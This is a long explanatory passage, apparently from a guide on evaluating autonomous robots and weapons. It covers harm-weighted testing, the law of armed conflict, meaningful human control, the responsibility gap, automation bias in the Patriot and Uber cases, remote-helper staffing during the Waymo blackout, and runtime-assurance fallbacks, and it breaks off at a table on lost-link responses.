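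Weighting failures by harm shows a difference that the average hides. If a late delivery counts as 1 and an injury as h, the automatic truck does 252 units of harm and the autonomous truck does 45 + h. The autonomous truck is therefore worse if an injury counts for more than 207 late deliveries, and few people would give an injury less weight than that. Reasonable people will choose different values of h, so testers should publish the row for each class next to the total, so that readers can recalculate the total with their own weights.

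This result doesn't mean the army has to go back to the automatic truck. Suppose engineers add a fixed rule that the autonomous truck must stop for anything on the road that it can't identify. It then gives up on 60 of the blocked roads instead of 20, but it hits nobody, so the army has accepted 40 extra delays to prevent one injury. The truck has 85 failures, all late deliveries, which is a third as many as the automatic truck has.

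The army might never have found the problem in an ordinary trial. The autonomous truck hits someone about once in 1,000 trips, so a trial of 200 trips would pass without an injury 82 per cent of the time. The report would then show a truck with a fifth of the failures and no injuries. Testers do better to stage the dangerous encounters with dummies. By the rule of three, they need 300 encounters without a collision to be 95 per cent confident that the truck fails in no more than one in 100. Waiting for 300 encounters on the road would take about 30,000 trips. The dummies' clothing, posture and lighting need to vary, or the encounters won't count as 300 separate tests.

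## Judging whether its conduct is ethically adequate

The army in the last example could count an injury as being as bad as 100 late deliveries and still prefer the autonomous supply truck, even though the truck ran someone over. Ethical adequacy therefore needs a separate test, which covers both the robot's conduct and whether someone remains answerable for it.

Most of the writing on this test concerns weapons, where mistakes are most serious and the law is most explicit. Much of the reasoning also applies to autonomous trucks and patrol robots.

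### The legal minimum in war and in policing

The law of armed conflict places three main duties on an attacker. Distinction means aiming only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution means taking all feasible steps to avoid or reduce that harm. The law also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

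Kuptel and Williams conclude that international law lets a state delegate military functions to a machine, provided it can use the machine in full compliance with these duties. The law does not require perfection. After a mistake, the legal questions are whether the commander had reasonable grounds for using that system in that environment and whether feasible precautions would have prevented the harm. A commander who does not understand how the machine responds to likely situations would struggle to show that the grounds were reasonable or that no feasible precaution would have prevented the harm.

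Human rights law governs policing, and it makes the use of deadly force depend on what a person is doing. In war, by contrast, an army may attack enemy soldiers because they are soldiers, even while they sleep. A machine used in policing would have to recognise an immediate danger to life, estimate the harm its own force would cause, and determine when milder means had run out. Kuptel and Williams expect a weapon without these abilities to violate human rights unless human operators are suitably involved.

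A machine that recognises uniforms perfectly could therefore be of some use on a battlefield but not in policing. The depot's patrol robot falls under the policing rule, so even identifying a thief with certainty would not justify hurting the thief as they ran away.

### A schema for security robots

*An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2017) sets out a three-step procedure for buyers who need more detail than these principles provide. The Swiss defence ministry's technology centre funded the work.

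The evaluator first checks whether the schema applies. The machine must be able to sense, compute, act on its surroundings and communicate, at least in a rudimentary way. The evaluator then rates it low, medium or high on energy supply, independence from human control, interaction with its surroundings, learning, and mobility. The schema covers any machine that rates high on at least one of these and excludes those that rate low on all five. The patrol robot rates high on independence because it works alone most of the night and can call for help or return to its dock. The line-follower is a borderline case because it moves only along a prepared path.

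The second step is to decide whether the machine's makers or users intend it to harm. A gun is the most obvious sign of this intent, but a blinding laser, a siren loud enough to damage hearing or a design meant to terrify also counts. A robot's weight alone is not a sign, because any large robot can injure someone by accident. If the depot's owner fits the patrol robot with such a siren, the robot moves into the stricter category.

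In the third step, every robot faces 29 criteria, and a robot intended to harm faces eight more. The evaluator rates each criterion green, amber or red, or grey if it does not apply. These six show the range:

| Criterion | Applies to | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | All robots | People can cut the power at any time | The robot runs for long periods in which nobody can intervene |
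| Behaviour recorder | All robots | It stores the relevant data securely | There is none, or it is insecure |
| Dilemmas | All robots | The robot can warn operators in advance, and its own choices make sense to an informed person | Its choices contradict professional practice, or nobody can predict them |
| Responsibility | All robots | Every operator has a defined role and training for it | Nobody can reasonably assign responsibility for a failure |
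| Proportionality | Robots intended to harm | A person controls every such judgement | Such judgements are certain to arise, and human control is not guaranteed |
| Place of use | Robots intended to harm | In the air or under water | On land |

The energy criterion counts directly against leaving a robot alone, and Christen and colleagues give underwater systems as an example of a red rating. A red rating increases the justification the buyer must give, but no number of red ratings rules a system out. For an unarmed robot mapping an empty seabed, that justification is easy to give.

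Under the dilemma criterion, a robot that stops whenever every option would cause some harm gets only an amber rating, because stopping is not always a safe fallback. If a rescue robot can't choose which of two victims to save and therefore withdraws, both may die.

Christen and colleagues leave landmines out of the schema because a mine responds in one simple way and a person makes the important decision of where to lay it. They warn that a system outside the schema isn't necessarily safe. Anyone comparing an autonomous robot with an automatic one should rate both on the relevant criteria, or the automatic machine will have no red ratings merely because nobody rated it.

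### Malfunction, misuse, unintended consequences and benefits

Evaluating one machine at a time can miss effects that appear only when armies use many of them. The ethics chapter of Kuptel and Williams's guidance has a broader scope and sorts the issues into four categories.

A system malfunctions when it acts in a way inconsistent with its intended function, as when the supply truck mistakes a person for debris. It is misused when someone deliberately uses it for something it was not designed to do. Kuptel and Williams give the example of sending a self-navigating truck into a crowd. A human driver can refuse such an order but the truck can't, and because few people need to take part, whoever gave the order may not be identified. The guidance recommends building in constraints against illegal actions and requiring higher-level authorization for certain tasks.

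Robot trucks can have unintended consequences even if they all work properly and nobody misuses them. A government that risks only machines may become more willing to use force. If opponents find that burning robot convoys does not weaken public support for a war, they may attack civilians instead. Villagers may fear the machines that bring them aid.

The benefits include fewer driver deaths, fewer accidents caused by tiredness, and possibly a better ability to tell soldiers from civilians. Kuptel and Williams add that governments might be more willing to send forces to stop a genocide, because they would lose fewer lives by using force. Wars could become more frequent for the same reason. The guidance treats both effects as possibilities and does not estimate which is larger. An officer buying one truck can do little about either, but can do a great deal about malfunction and misuse.

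### Arkin's case for better conduct than soldiers'

Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, makes the strongest claim about benefits. Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, does not expect robots to behave perfectly in battle, but he is convinced that they can behave more ethically than human soldiers. He gives six reasons:

- A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure.
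- It may eventually have better sensors than a person for observing a battlefield.
- Engineers can build it without fear, anger or frustration.
- It need not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations. Arkin thinks this human failing contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
- It can combine information from more sources before it fires.
- It could monitor the conduct of everyone in a mixed team and report violations, which might deter them.

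Arkin's evidence about people comes largely from a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property needlessly. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated non-combatants.

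The survey shows that the human baseline is poor, especially under stress, but it contains no information about robots. Arkin describes what a robot could do if engineers solved what he calls "daunting problems", including turning the laws of war into rules a machine can use and telling combatants from non-combatants. A robot without anger has one less cause of wrongdoing, but it could still mistake a farmer's spade for a rifle. It may also lack the pity that sometimes stops a soldier from firing.

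### The ethical governor

Arkin's group also designed software to keep a robot's use of force within the law. An abstract reproduced in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007) lists four parts: a component that suppresses unethical actions just before the robot carries them out, behaviour designed from the start to respect ethical limits, emotion-like functions that adapt the robot after a violation, and a mechanism that tells operators who is responsible for deploying the robot. According to Route Fifty's *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008), Arkin first described the set of all behaviours that could produce a lethal response, then constrained it with rules based on the Geneva Conventions.

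Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe the suppressing component. If P is the set of lethal responses that the constraints permit, and the robot proposes response r, the governor's output is

G(r) = r if r is in P, and no lethal response otherwise

When the governor blocks a response, it notifies the robot's planning software, which can look for another course of action, and warns the operator that the response might have broken a constraint. Hyman, a technology journalist, reports that a message would also go to military lawyers for later review.

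The governor can only block force, so it is a sensible addition to any armed robot. But like the Monterey researchers' readable orders for underwater robots, it depends on how accurately the robot perceives its surroundings. If the software labels a child with a toy gun as an armed combatant, the governor will not block the shot. Blocking a shot can also lead to the deaths of people the robot is defending.

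### Who answers for a robot's crime

Even a well-governed robot will sometimes kill the wrong person. In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. He argues that it could not be the designers, who built the weapon to make its own choices, the commander, who did not choose the victims, or the machine, which nobody can meaningfully punish. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

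Several replies place responsibility within institutions. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can determine who is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does by taking an office that offers prestige in return. Kuptel and Williams add that commanders remain criminally responsible for breaches they order through autonomous systems or culpably fail to prevent.

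These arrangements ensure that someone is formally responsible, but not that blaming that person would be fair. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, point out that a war crime requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. A careful commander whose weapon behaves in a way nobody foresaw may have none of these, so a court might be unable to convict anyone.

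*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) distinguishes between being answerable and being accountable. A person is answerable if they are in a position to explain and justify what happened, and accountable if they deserve blame for it. An officer who takes the post in advance becomes answerable. Whether the officer is also accountable depends on what they knew and could control.

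Sparrow's gap is therefore real but avoidable in many cases. Sending a weapon among civilians without knowing how it will behave can be reckless, and then the commander deserves blame for that decision. Written operating limits make such fault easier to establish. The section leader is at fault if they send the supply truck down a village street outside its approved conditions, and the manufacturer is at fault if it knew that the truck mistook people on the ground for debris and did not disclose it. If everyone took proper care and someone still died, the death may be an accident like those that ordinary equipment causes.

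### The objection from dignity

Some people would object to robots that kill even if the robots never made a mistake. As Amoroso and Tamburrini state the argument, a person facing an autonomous weapon has nobody to appeal to, whereas they could appeal to a human attacker's shared humanity. Kuptel and Williams report two related arguments, that a machine has no life to defend and so no right of self-defence, and that, unlike a soldier, it is not an agent of the state.

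The best reply is that people do the killing, using the weapon as their means. An artillery shell can't respond to an appeal either, and the gunner who fired it from 20 kilometres away may never see whom it hits. Kuptel and Williams therefore suggest examining whether targeting decisions can be linked to operators or commanders.

This answers the objection only in part. A gunner chooses a place and a moment, while the user of a roaming weapon may choose neither. The similarity to artillery could also count against artillery. But the objection applies equally to a landmine, whose victim has nobody to appeal to, so it gives no reason to prefer an automatic weapon to an autonomous one. It does give a reason to restrict both to targets such as incoming missiles and empty vehicles. Better test results can't answer the objection, because it doesn't depend on how well the weapon performs.

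### Proportionality and calculation

Another objection is that a machine can't compute proportionality. The attacker has to compare civilian deaths with military advantage, and these have no common unit. Kuptel and Williams wrote in 2014 that machines able to make such judgements reliably were far beyond the technology of the time, and that people had to stay in control until such machines existed.

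If Kozlovski is right, better technology may not be enough, because the reasons people weigh do not always favour one course of action. Two conscientious commanders with the same facts might reach different decisions without either being irrational. If software returns a single answer in such a case, the reasons did not determine that answer, but its user may think they did. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects the related argument that autonomous weapons are wrong because nobody can codify moral reasoning. It holds that such weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

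A commander can often avoid having the weapon weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Suppose a commander sends a weapon against a radar station and sets it not to attack if anyone who might be a civilian is within 200 metres, a distance chosen so that the blast would not reach them. The expected civilian harm is then close to zero, so it is not excessive, however small the military advantage. The weapon still has to detect people, which is difficult.

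Setting the permitted civilian harm in advance works only if the limit is zero or nearly so. A commander might accept two civilian deaths to destroy a radar because it is guiding missiles that morning. By the afternoon the missiles may have gone, and two deaths would be excessive, but the weapon would still be acting on the morning's judgement. If the limit is higher, someone has to renew the decision, or the authorisation has to expire.

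### Tracking and tracing

The responsibility gap and the problem of stale judgements both concern the link between a person's decision and what a machine later does. In 2013, the British group Article 36 proposed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over attacks. States discussing a treaty adopted the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. US policy refers instead to "appropriate levels of human judgment".

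*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a philosophical definition of such control. The paper starts from a theory that people are responsible for their actions only if they act through a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. The paper turns these requirements into two conditions for machines.

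The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander would call off an attack if children were present. The weapon tracks this reason only if it would detect children when they were there, not report them when they were absent, and change its behaviour accordingly. A system can have a good record without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting the snow in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

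The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, and the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition because no one person understands both.

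Under this account, a person can have control without watching. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that control does not require closeness in space or time, and that being present is not enough, since a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. The surroundings can also help. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a separate lane, like the supply truck's at the checkpoint.

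Meaningful human control does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may satisfy both conditions for such control, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly to blame. Control makes wrongdoing attributable, but an evaluator still has to check the conduct against the law. Kozlovski also sees a problem for the tracking condition, because it is unclear what a system should do when the relevant reasons it tracks do not favour one action.

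### Different levels of control for different tasks

Amoroso and Tamburrini base their account of human control on three functions it should serve. A person should be able to stop a malfunction from harming civilians, it should be possible to hold someone accountable, and a moral agent should make the decisions that affect people's lives. They think no single formula can achieve this for every weapon, so they set a default and allow exceptions depending on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. They take their five levels of control, with small changes, from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

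| Level | Division of work | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere, as a default |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere, as a default |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | Against targets that people chose during planning, or where there are no civilians, such as on the high seas |
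| L4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can veto | In purely defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming shells and rockets |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere |

Features that make a weapon harder to predict, such as learning, swarming or loitering in search of targets, move the requirement back towards the top of the table.

The British Brimstone missile illustrates the difficult boundary between a person choosing targets and a weapon choosing them. If an operator fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as L1, because the operator chose the targets. But Brimstone could also search an area and find its own targets. The Royal Air Force found this mode incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 it issued an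 urgent requirement for a version that let a person select the target.

The two accounts disagree about L5. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open the possibility that a highly autonomous weapon could remain under meaningful control if technology, training and institutions improved enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule this out, except where the time and area are so narrow that every targeting decision can be reliably traced to a person. For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini's default is safer, because nobody can easily verify tracking among civilians. For unarmed robots, such as supply trucks, tracking and tracing are more useful, because the five levels only describe control over targeting.

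### A human decision that went wrong

A case from Afghanistan shows that a person's judgement can meet one of the two conditions and fail the other. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in the mountains in August 2009, when Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers. After twenty hours of fighting, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was approaching, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they shot at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

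In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, tracing succeeded because Ramos understood his weapons and his position, and he answered for the result at once. Tracking failed because his decision responded to reports that did not match the facts. Arkin could fairly cite the incident as an example of tired people interpreting new information to fit what they already expect. Ramos accepts that software combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome.

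He nevertheless opposes letting a machine make the decision. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, he writes, but in close combat on the ground a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Christen and colleagues likewise rate land as the hardest setting, which supports this part of his argument. He concludes that "AI computes; it does not judge," and predicts that no amount of data or computing power will change that, but one firefight can't establish this stronger claim. The incident better supports using software to check a human decision than leaving the decision to the software or the human alone.

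### A landmine or a weapon that recognises a child

Ramos and Arkin compare machines with soldiers, but autonomous weapons can also be compared with automatic ones. An anti-personnel mine responds to weight, so it treats a soldier and a child alike, as does a fixed sentry gun that fires at anything warm. An autonomous weapon that can tell a soldier from a child seems certain to behave more ethically than either.

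Whether it does depends on how many people it encounters. The number of children it hits is

children hit = children who come within reach × share of them it fires on

The following figures are invented, and assume for simplicity that each gun hits everyone it fires at.

| Weapon | Children within reach in a year | Share it fires on | Children hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gun that fires at anything warm, on open ground | 50 | 100% | 50 |
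| Fixed gun that recognises children, on open ground | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| The same recognition software on a vehicle that searches the whole district | 5,000 | 2% | 100 |
| Fixed gun that fires at anything warm, behind a fence with warnings | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Fixed gun that recognises children, behind the same fence | 1 | 2% | 0.02 |

In the same place, discrimination reduces the harm by 98 per cent. But when the weapon is free to roam, it encounters a hundred times as many children as the crude fixed gun did and hits twice as many. The advantage disappears once it encounters 50 times as many children (1/0.02). The actual harm would probably be greater, because the software would be operating in streets where nobody had tested it.

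How long a weapon stays active matters as much as how far it can move. A mine can't move, but it may stay live for decades after the war ends, and eventually the people who walk over it are all civilians. An autonomous weapon that switches itself off after six hours is much better in this respect. On the other hand, an army can map and mark a minefield so that villagers know where not to walk, but it can't map where a roaming weapon will be. An autonomous weapon is therefore most clearly better than an automatic one when it does the same job within equally narrow limits of place and time, but can also distinguish legitimate targets from civilians.

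Doing better than a mine is a low standard. A gun that fires at anything warm where 50 children a year pass by violates the duty of distinction, so an improvement on it may still be unlawful. To meet that duty, the weapon would have to spare not only children but also a medic, a farmer carrying a rifle to protect against wolves, and a soldier who has just dropped his weapon and raised his hands. If it can't, the army should compare it with a gun that a person fires, or with a fence and no gun.

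The same trade-off affects robots that can't hurt anyone. The line-following robot at the depot films the same strip of ground every night, and the neighbours can find out exactly what its camera sees. The autonomous robot is better at leaving the electrician alone, but it may also turn its camera towards a noise in the next garden. Its owner can keep that advantage without recording the neighbours by having the software black out everything beyond the property line before it stores the picture.

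## Replacing the constant watcher

People who object to leaving a robot alone usually assume that someone watching it would catch its mistakes. The ICRC points out that a watcher needs three things at once: an up-to-date grasp of the situation, enough time to step in, and a means of doing so, such as a radio link or a brake pedal. A watcher can therefore prevent harm only if

time until harm > time to notice + time to understand + time to act

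A person watches the screen constantly to shorten the time to notice a problem. This does less to shorten the other two times, and it may not shorten the first by much on a long, quiet shift.

### What the watcher could see and do

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, points out that designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can keep effective watch for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. The watcher also loses skill through lack of practice, yet has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the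 process. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency doesn't have that time to understand what is happening.

An accident during the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that human supervisors may have little information with which to check a system's judgement. On 23 March, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British defence ministry's summary of its inquiry, the operators saw the symbol for an incoming missile, received no reply to an electronic identification request, and had about a minute to decide. They could have held their fire, but they had little independent information to suggest that they should. The equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace was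 still on its way from the United States, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

Ten days later a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the operators' screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. A commander told the crew to ready its launchers, without ordering it to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

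The ICRC mentions air-defence weapons that shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them. This description fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado, because the people who shot down the Tornado chose to fire. The Tornado case is closer to what the ICRC calls automation bias, or placing too much confidence in a machine. A red stop button would not have helped in either case, because the operators did not know they had a reason to press it.

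On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator behind the wheel had a brake pedal and could have seen the danger, but was looking down at a phone streaming a television show until about a second before the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded her previous movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The car's alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

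The car was travelling at 44 miles an hour and was about 110 metres from Herzberg when it first detected her. A driver who took a second and a half to react could have stopped in under 60 metres. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It blamed the operator's distraction, but also Uber, which had cut each car's crew from two people to one and had done too little to keep operators from becoming complacent when the automation usually worked.

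Removing the constant watcher therefore reduces safety less than it seems to if a robot's failures are rare and happen quickly. The reduction is greater when failures develop slowly and visibly, as when a survey boat drifts off course.

An alert can replace a person watching for problems if it comes early enough for someone busy with other things to respond. If a depot guard needs three minutes to wake up, read the message and look through the camera, a patrol robot has to stay harmless for three minutes after it sends the alert. It should therefore back away from an intruder before alerting the guard. The message should include what the robot detected, what it is doing while it waits, and how long it can keep doing it.

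### How many robots one person can help

A person who no longer watches one robot can help several. Researchers estimate how many from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot performs acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again, including the time spent finding out what has happened. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, relate them to fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle:

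fan-out = NT/IT + 1

The 1 stands for the robot the person is currently helping. If a patrol robot runs for 10 minutes between problems and the guard needs one minute to solve each, the guard can handle 11 robots. If a confusing display doubles the guard's time to two minutes, the number falls to six. The owner would have to double the robots' neglect time to make up for it, so a clearer display may be cheaper.

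The formula assumes that the robots work in conditions like those in which the owner measured both times, and that no two robots need help at once. If the 11 robots run into trouble at random, with the same average times, then by standard queueing theory each waits a little over two minutes on average for the guard. That is longer than the help takes, even though the guard is idle for 16 per cent of the night. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) therefore added waiting time to interaction time in the formula. With that change, the guard can handle six patrol robots, and each waits about 40 seconds on average.

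Random trouble is still a mild case, because one robot's problem has nothing to do with another's.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road while they waited. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's product director told the city's supervisors that the cars had coped well early on, and that requests built up as the blackout lasted into the evening.

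*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Other accounts give more than 1,500 stalled cars, but one car may have stopped several times. According to San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026), Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

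Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 taxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is one assistant for every 43 cars. By the fan-out formula, one assistant can handle that many if each car runs 42 times as long between requests as the assistant takes to answer one. Waymo doesn't publish either time.

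An invented example with the same numbers of cars and assistants shows how the arrangement can fail. Suppose each request takes a minute to answer and a car normally runs for 84 minutes between requests. Half of the assistants are then busy at any moment. If a power cut hits 500 of the cars and each of those runs for only five minutes between requests, answering the whole fleet promptly would occupy about 113 assistants. With only 70, the wait settles at nearly six minutes, and almost 290 of the 500 cars are standing still at any moment. The power cut affects only a sixth of the fleet, but if all the cars share one queue, cars in cities that still have power wait just as long for help.

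A company can restore the balance between requests and staff by adding assistants, making cars request help less often, or taking cars off the road. Waymo has mainly described the second remedy, an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also told city supervisors that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company's representative couldn't say how many people it had added. Better software for power cuts is useful, but the next surge in requests may have another cause. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the parking area for the city's fireworks, according to KQED (2026).

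Taking cars off the road works whatever the cause. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having trouble. Waymo suspended it later that day. With a rule written in advance, such as stopping new trips when the average wait passes one minute, people busy with the emergency would not have to make that decision.

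The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the taxis were blocking others. If an assistant clears the third car in a line, that car still can't move until the two ahead of it do. Smith was writing before all the facts were known, but he suspected that poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

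### Rules for remote helpers in 2026

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, some of which took effect later. The state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt Article 3.7* distinguishes remote assistants, who give a car information, advice or a new goal, from remote drivers, who steer or brake it in real time. Assistants need a driving licence, plus training and certification for each type of request. Remote drivers must also have held a licence for three years with an almost clean record.

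The company must tell the DMV how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants it needs. It must also report the average and longest delays on the link between car and assistant. But the requirements for remote assistants set no minimum number of staff and no deadline for answering a car's request.

From 1 July 2026, California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8* requires companies running the most automated light vehicles to staff a telephone line and answer emergency services within 30 seconds. Whoever answers must know the car's situation and be able to stop it, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it. If officials declare an emergency zone, the company has two minutes to order its fleet to leave or avoid it. These provisions address the kind of trouble San Francisco had, but a fast answer helps an ambulance only if the assistant can then get the car to move,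 and a fire chief told KQED that sometimes they can't.

These rules are separate from the state Public Utilities Commission's rules for robotaxis, which Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) says are unchanged. There were still no national standards for remote helpers in March 2026, when Senator Edward Markey published an inquiry into seven companies and promised a bill to create some. None of the companies disclosed how often its helpers intervene, and each decides for itself how much delay in the connection is dangerous (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). All said their cars would ignore dangerous advice from a helper, but an NTSB investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this, according to the inquiry. A helper who sees a street through a camera for a few seconds can be wrong, so a car needs its own limits even when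 following instructions.

### A simple controller in reserve

Remote help takes seconds at best, so software has to handle anything that needs a faster response. Engineers can't fully verify the complex software that makes a robot autonomous, but runtime assurance lets them limit the damage it can do. They pair it with a monitor, which checks a short list of limits many times a second, and a backup controller, which can take over and perform one simple manoeuvre such as braking to a halt. Both are simple enough to verify thoroughly. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

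The monitor has to act before the robot crosses a limit, while the backup can still prevent it. Let R be the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the robot within its limits. If the complex software proposes command u, then

command = u if the next state is in R, and the backup command otherwise

Suppose the patrol robot must not leave the depot and is heading for the property line at 2 metres a second. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act, and they slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. The robot therefore travels 2 × 0.3 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.6 metres before it halts, by the stopping formula used for the supply truck. Its position may also be wrong by a metre, so the backup has to take over by the time the robot is 2.6 metres from the line, or the robot could stop outside the depot.

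The US Air Force's F-16s carry a system of this type to prevent crashes into the ground. It compares the predicted flight path with a terrain map and, at the last moment when recovery is possible, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Here the pilot, who may have passed out, fills the role of the complex controller that nobody can verify.

Like Arkin's ethical governor, runtime assurance depends on accurate perception. If the monitor uses the same person-detecting software as the robot, it will make the same mistakes. A separate sensor that stops the robot for any solid object ahead is cruder but fails for different reasons. The Uber car had a similar system, Volvo's built-in emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, to keep the two from interfering with each other. In Volvo's later simulations, the built-in system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17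 of 20 variations.

### When the fallback does the harm

Verification can establish that a backup controller pulls over correctly, but not that pulling over is the right thing to do. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres.

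According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had classified the crash as a side collision. Moving out of traffic is usually sensible after a minor side collision. Exponent, the engineering consultancy Cruise hired to investigate, found that one of the car's cameras had captured the woman's feet and lower legs, but the software did not track her. In Endsley's terms, the car had some perception of her but no comprehension, and it carried out a fallback designed for a different situation.

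Cruise changed its software so that cars would stay where they were after crashes like this one. Staying put is right after a collision, but as a general rule it would leave cars in the way of emergency crews, as happened in December 2025. California's regulations define a minimal risk condition, the state a car should reach when it can't continue, as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. They also call for a description of how a failing car will move clear of traffic where practicable, which is what the Cruise car was trying to do. Smith argues that simply pausing in a live lane, where a human driver would not, shouldn't qualify as a safe fallback.

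A robot needs enough situational awareness to choose between fallbacks, and a default for when it lacks that awareness. After a collision, for example, a self-driving car should check whether it can tell where the thing it hit is. If it can see the other vehicle ten metres behind, it may pull over. If something hit the car and has since disappeared from view, the car should stay still and call someone, even if that causes a traffic jam.

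### When the link drops

A robot that loses contact can stop, return or continue. Each suits different work:

| Response | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
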